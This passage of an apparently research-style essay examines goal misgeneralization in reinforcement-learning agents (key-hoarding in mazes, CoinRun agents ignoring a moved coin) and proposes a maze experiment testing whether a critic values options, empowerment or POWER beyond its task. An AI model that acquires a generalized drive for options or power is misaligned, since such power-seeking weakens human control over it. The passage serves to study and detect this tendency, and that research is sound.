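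A general preference for options would lead to the same behaviour, since holding more keys lets an agent reach more combinations of keys and open chests. A tool that opened new parts of the maze but never helped with chests would separate the two explanations, because the narrow rule gives an agent no reason to pick it up.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Under standard training, agents kept overvaluing keys until about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys. They also proved that a small share of such mazes may not be enough to correct the habit. If 1% of the mazes have surplus keys, an agent that wastes its time in all of those mazes loses at most 1% of the highest possible return, so training that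 stops within 1% of the optimum can leave the habit in place.

The habit depends on the mix of mazes, which fits the narrow rule well because the rule summarizes what keys were worth in training. But the same mazes might also weaken a general preference, so this dependence doesn't exclude one.

### A critic and its actor can learn different things

The key experiments are also limited because they record what the actor does, not how the critic rates states. Langosco and colleagues examined a critic's output in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps toward a coin, and found that the actor's behavior and the critic's ratings can differ. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

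Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. Its ratings were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's rating typically peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to stop at the wall that the critic had learned to rate highly.

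So an agent that hoards keys needn't have a critic that overvalues them, and a critic might overvalue options that its actor ignores.

### A direct test

The same method would work for options. An experimenter would change the options in a scene, keep the task the same and see whether the critic's rating changes.

The test needs mazes small enough for exact calculation. After training an actor and a critic on a task, one would compute the true on-policy value $V^\pi(s)$ of every state, along with its empowerment, option count and POWER. Then one would fit the critic's ratings $\hat V(s)$ to

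$$\hat V(s) = a + b\,V^\pi(s) + c\,M(s) + \text{error}$$

where $M$ is one of the three measures. If the critic has learned only its task, $b$ should be close to 1 and $c$ close to 0. This fit can mislead, though. States with more options often do have higher task value, so if the critic estimates that value imprecisely, $M$ may help predict its ratings even though the critic has learned nothing about options as such.

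Directly changing the options avoids most of this problem. For example, suppose a hall has two doors, one to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step and one to an empty room, and an agent always enters the room with the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the hall's value for this agent is 9, and none of the changes in the table affects it. The POWER column assumes goals with independent uniform rewards, except that rooms with different wallpaper always share a reward.

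| Change to the hall | Task value | Option count | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Add two empty rooms, each with its own door | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Make the empty room's door lead to one of seven empty rooms at random | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Turn the empty room into four that differ only in wallpaper, each with its own door | 9 | 5 | 2.32 | 0.67 |

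If the critic tracks only its task, it should rate all four versions at 9. If it tracks the option count, all three changes should raise its rating. If it tracks empowerment, the wallpaper should raise the rating and the random door should not change it. If it tracks POWER, the random door should lower the rating slightly and the wallpaper should not change it.

The researchers would have to run the actor in every altered hall, because a new door might distract it and lower the hall's true value. They would also need halls with locked doors that look almost the same as the open ones. If a locked door raised the rating as much as an open one, the critic would be responding to how the door looks, not to the options it adds. This comparison is fair only if the critic learned during training to tell locked doors from open ones.

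It would be worth repeating the test on critics with different training. If a critic has learned from many tasks without knowing which one it faces, the correct rating is already an average over those tasks. Adding a room that holds a reward in some tasks should raise that average, so the test must add only rooms that never hold a reward in any training task. If the rating still rose, the critic would have generalized its preference for more doors beyond the cases in which more doors had led to more reward. A critic trained on a single task, with the reward always in the same room, would never have experienced more doors leading to more reward, so a rise in its rating would be much stronger evidence that critics come to value options without being trained to.
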